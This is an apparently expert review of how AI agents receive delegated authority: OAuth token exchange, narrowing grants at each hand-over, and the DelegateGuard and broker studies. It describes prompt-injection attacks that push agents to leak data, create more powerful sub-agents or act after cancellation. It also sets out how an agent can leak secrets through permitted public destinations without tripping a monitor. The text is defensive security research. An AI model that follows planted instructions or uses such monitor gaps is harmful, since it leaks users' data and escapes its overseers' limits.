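*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can name both Alice and the agent (delegation) or only Alice (impersonation), in which case the service can't tell the agent from her.

To get a delegation token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Alice and another that represents itself. If Alice has asked for a summary of her invoices, the new token could contain this:

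```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1791381660,
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example.com/assistant" }
}
```

The field `sub` (subject) names Alice, and `act` (actor) names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the audience, the expiry time and the permission. The authorization server normally signs the token, so the agent can't edit it. The mail provider could refuse this agent while still accepting Alice's own requests, and its log would show both names.

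The standard leaves several decisions to whoever deploys it. The authorization server decides whether to name the agent. The new token may carry fewer permissions than the old one, but the standard doesn't require that. It also doesn't specify which programs to trust, although Alice's own token can name a party allowed to act for her.

Longer chains of delegation are harder to handle. Suppose Alice lets Bob ask her agent about the project, and the agent looks up the answer in her tracker. The token could list Bob inside the agent's entry, as an earlier actor. But under the standard, services are to ignore earlier actors in access decisions, so the tracker could log Bob's name but not refuse the request because of it. The authorization server would have to apply Bob's limits beforehand, by issuing a token with fewer permissions.

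Services also differ in how they represent the agent. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says existing standards don't define a consistent way to do this, which forces companies to use their own conventions. The draft would always keep three identities separate: the registered client, the person whose authority is in use, and the actor using it. It is one author's proposal and not yet a standard.

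### A request for one action on one object

The permission `mail.read` in the sample token covers Alice's whole mailbox. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a more detailed format. An agent that needs to read one message could ask for this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "https://mail.example.com/messages",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example.com/api"],
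    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "message-2207"
  }
]
```

The authorization server shows Alice the request. If she agrees, the server associates these details with the token and makes them available to the mail provider, which must enforce them. A payment request can likewise name the amount, the recipient and the account number. The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognize.

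If a client requests the actions "read" and "write" on "contacts" and "photos" in a single entry, it gets all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and write to photos should send two entries. The request usually passes through the user's browser, where the user can change it. To prevent this, the client has to sign the request or send it directly to the authorization server.

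The format has no general rule for deciding whether one request asks for less than another. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Each service must therefore define its own types, decide how the consent page displays them, and write the code that enforces them. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard also gives clients no way to look up descriptions of these types, so an agent can't find out what to request from an unfamiliar service unless the developers have arranged it beforehand. The draft proposes a way to publish the descriptions.

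### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

In the invoice example, Alice's agent passed a task to a finance agent but left out the read-only limit. Attenuation prevents this because each hand-over can narrow authority but never widen it.

An authorization server can pass along the user's authority by issuing a token with narrower permissions at each step. Some tokens, such as macaroons, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. According to Surapani and colleagues, an agent could add a time limit or a permitted recipient before passing a macaroon to a sub-agent, as long as the receiving service can interpret the restriction.

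Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give exact rules for attenuation. Suppose Alice's agent uses a sub-agent to add up her invoices:

| | Alice's grant to the agent | The agent's grant to the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices/summarize | invoices/summarize/total |
| Data | Invoices, supplier contacts | Invoices |
| Operations | Read, send, delegate | Read, send |
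| Destinations | Alice's chat, the agent's notes | The agent's notes |
| Further hand-overs allowed | 1 | 0 |

The chain has three steps:

1. Alice asks for the summary. Trusted software, not the model, creates the first grant.
2. The agent requests a grant for the sub-agent. The software compares it with the first grant and refuses if it contains anything extra.
3. The sub-agent reads the invoices and sends the total to the agent's notes. The software checks both actions against the second grant.

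If D, O and S are the sets of permitted data, operations and destinations, and n is the number of further hand-overs, step 2 requires

D₂ ⊆ D₁, O₂ ⊆ O₁, S₂ ⊆ S₁ and n₂ < n₁.

The sub-agent's purpose must also match the agent's or fall within it. If a planted instruction made the agent request permission for the sub-agent to pay an invoice, the software would refuse, because "pay" isn't in the agent's own grant.

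Now suppose Alice cancels the task at 14:10, while the sub-agent's job is waiting in a queue. The job starts at 14:12 and tries to send the total. Nobody has revoked the sub-agent's own grant, but the software follows the chain upward, finds that Alice revoked the first grant, and blocks the send.

This works because the software looks up the current state of the whole chain. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry would accept the sub-agent's token until it expired. In Token Exchange, canceling the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens obtained with it. The standard's sample tokens include one that lasts a minute and one that lasts an hour. If Alice canceled ten minutes after the exchange, the one-hour token would work for another fifty minutes. The service could instead check each token with the authorization server when it arrives, which takes an extra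 request. Neither method can recall data the sub-agent has already sent.

### How DelegateGuard works

DelegateGuard applies these rules through a reference monitor, a program that the agent can't bypass. The monitor creates the first grant, approves or refuses each hand-over, revokes grants, and decides whether to allow each proposed action.

Each grant has an unforgeable identifier, which makes the grant a capability in roughly Hardy's sense. It contains the five items in the table, the name of the agent that holds it, and a revocation flag. The identifier also links to the parent grant. Grants in the prototype have no expiry time, though a deployment could add one.

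The software that connects each data source attaches labels, such as "private email". The monitor relies on these labels and never reads the text an agent sends. A component called the adapter turns the user's task into the first grant. In the prototype, it does this by filling in a template.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five workflows:

| Workflow | Protected data | Permitted destination |
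|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | A private thread | A reply to the user |
| Scheduling | A list of attendees | The internal calendar |
| Summarizing a contract | Confidential clauses | A reply to the user |
| Reviewing code | An undisclosed security flaw | A comment on the code repository |
| Following up with a customer | The customer's record | An internal note |

Each attack placed malicious instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The instructions told the agent to send data outside, create a more powerful sub-agent, or act after the user had canceled. There were 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks, each with a harmless counterpart.

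DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. The researchers treat this only as a check that the code follows its rules, because every attack required something the grant excluded. The monitor also made no mistakes in their run over 517,401 emails from the former energy company Enron, and the same caveat applies.

They then let language models choose the actions. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor stopped every attempt. In a longer test, Qwen could exchange messages with other agents and try again after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents still completed all 45 harmless tasks.

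All nine leaks came from the code review workflow. The agent was allowed to post comments on the repository, and outsiders could read them.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

The researchers also wrote 26 attacks for an adversary who knew the rules, most of which used only authority the agent already had. They compared DelegateGuard with simpler defenses and ran two extra tests of five cases each:

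| Defense | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Harmless tasks blocked (of 5) | Actions that ran after cancellation (of 5) | Wrong data sent to a permitted destination (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules on where labeled data may go | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter that blocks secret text | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

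DelegateGuard did no better than a list of permitted destinations at preventing leaks. It did better in the last two columns because a simple list contains no information about canceled tasks or which data an agent may send. The filter stopped every leak but also blocked most of the useful work. The test was also easier than real use, because the filter looked for a known marker in the secret text, while a real filter would have to recognize a paraphrase.

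The pattern was similar in 450 complete runs with scripted agents. Data leaked in 73% of attacked runs without a defense and in 20% with DelegateGuard, which let every harmless task finish. The filter prevented every leak but let only 20% of the harmless tasks finish.

In one family of attacks, an agent could send secret data while declaring that the data had no labels, and an empty set of labels fits within any grant. Under the paper's design, agents can't remove labels this way, but the monitor in this test accepted whatever labels the agent declared. Anyone who deploys the design would have to track labels outside the agent.

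The remaining leaks follow from a proposition in the paper. Suppose a monitor considers the agent, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of data. If it allows an agent to send something to a destination that outsiders can read, it will also allow the agent to send a secret there.

The proof starts with a harmless comment that the monitor permits, then replaces its text with the secret. The monitor also permits the second comment because nothing it checks has changed, and the outsider reads the secret.

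This result follows almost directly from the assumptions and resembles the earlier result that capabilities don't control what a deputy writes to a resource it is supposed to use. It is still useful to developers because it shows that a narrower grant can't solve this problem unless it removes the public destination. Attenuation is enough to stop an agent from reaching a forbidden destination, giving a sub-agent extra rights, or acting after a cancellation, but when a public destination is permitted, something has to examine the content sent there.

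The researchers recommend combining the two kinds of check but haven't tested the combination. Given how much the filter blocked, I wouldn't assume combining them will be easy. For code review, Alice could read each public comment before the agent posts it, which seems manageable if there are only a few.

### Eight requirements and what meets them

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, looked at how much of this is already available in existing software. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output and require that the agent still can't exceed the authority delegated to it. They derive eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, a planted instruction that gains extra rights, and a compromised sub-agent.

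They scored the default settings of four systems. They ran a scripted agent for LangGraph, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 authorization rules for MCP. They also scored nine standards based on their specifications. These include SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity; mutual TLS and DPoP, which tie a token to the program that holds it; OpenID Connect, for logins; and Biscuit, a token that holders can narrow, as they can with a macaroon.

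| Requirement | Met by default in the four systems? | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hand-over traces back to a person's grant | Partly, in MCP | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each hand-over can only narrow authority | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token is useless to another program | Partly, in MCP | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Tokens expire quickly | Yes, in MCP | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
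| Keys change automatically | Partly at most, in MCP | SPIFFE |
| Revocation promptly reaches every point of enforcement | Partly at most, in MCP | None |
| A complete log reveals tampering | Partly at most, in MCP | None |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partly, in MCP | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. Dantuluri and Sundi don't call this a vulnerability, because none of the three is presented as an authorization system. They note that the "Capability Gates" study reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. None of the four systems narrows authority at each hand-over, and none of the nine standards fully covers revocation or logging.

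The scores are the authors' own readings, and some are debatable. Their two tables differ on MCP for key changes, revocation and logging, so the table here uses "partly at most". The full mark for Token Exchange on tracing also seems generous, since an authorization server may issue a token that doesn't name the agent.

They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that combines several of these standards' methods and checks every tool call. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions under the broker, compared with all 8,100 when it had a broad token. The 8,100 is the size of the simulated system, so the ratio would change with a different one. More important, the sub-agent's reach under the broker depended on its task and not on how much the company had connected.

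They also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks. But they define such an attack as an authorized agent using its authority in an unintended way, and their broker can only refuse actions outside the grant. If Alice's agent may pay supplier invoices and a stranger's email gets it to pay a fake one within the limits, the broker would allow the payment. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they haven't released the broker or tested it with a live model.

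### What these designs cost

Many services accept only broad tokens. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify a recipient or a task. They find a similar gap in the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can limit what an agent may call but give the receiving service no information about which user's task justified the call. When a service accepts only broad tokens, Alice's gateway has to keep the token and enforce the narrower limits itself.

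Someone also has to write those limits. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in them by changing only the first grant. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out the permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 harmless tasks, a mistake that is much easier to notice because ordinary work fails. As with "summarize" in the invoice example, a user's request rarely states its limits, so software has to infer them or ask the user.

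The added delay seems small compared with a model's response, which takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. DelegateGuard needs one or two microseconds per decision, and the broker needs about 2.6 microseconds, plus 5.4 microseconds to issue a new token. Both measurements exclude the network, and a request to a distant authorization server would take much longer. Examining content is also slower. Dantuluri and Sundi report about 190 milliseconds for a full check by VotalAI's content model.

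Harm that an agent does within its granted permissions is the hardest to reduce. An agent can write a misleading summary using only the data it was supposed to read. It can also combine permitted facts into something nobody meant to reveal. For example, an assistant with access to Alice's calendar, location, email and contacts might work out a relationship that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits this kind of combination based on the original task.

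### One gateway or every service

A company can enforce limits at a single gateway, at each service, or at both. Surapani and colleagues describe the tradeoff as one between context and control. A check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the resource is harder to avoid. For a gateway like Alice's, which also coordinates the agent, the comparison looks like this:

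| | At the gateway | At each service |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Who asked, the task and the earlier steps | The object's current state and its access rules |
| Information often missing | What the service will do as a side effect | The person and task behind the token |
| How an agent could avoid the check | By connecting to the service directly | Only through a gap in the service's own checks |
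| Services that accept only broad tokens | Can still be covered | Must change first |
| Effect of one mistake | May expose every connected account | Usually stays within one service |

The gateway is the practical place to start, because Alice can't make her mail provider support detailed requests. But she has to close the direct route. Tran-Truong and colleagues say a monitor needs network rules that stop agents from opening their own connections.

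Relying on services alone would be risky at present. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one flaw in how they authenticated callers.

Where a service does accept narrow tokens, using both checks is better. If the gateway mistakes Bob's message for Alice's but holds only a token to read message 2207, it can reveal that message but can't send mail or open the rest of her inbox. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the checks to the risk: narrow tokens and a log for simple reads, a check at the server for medium-risk actions, and a new approval from the owner for payments and deletions.
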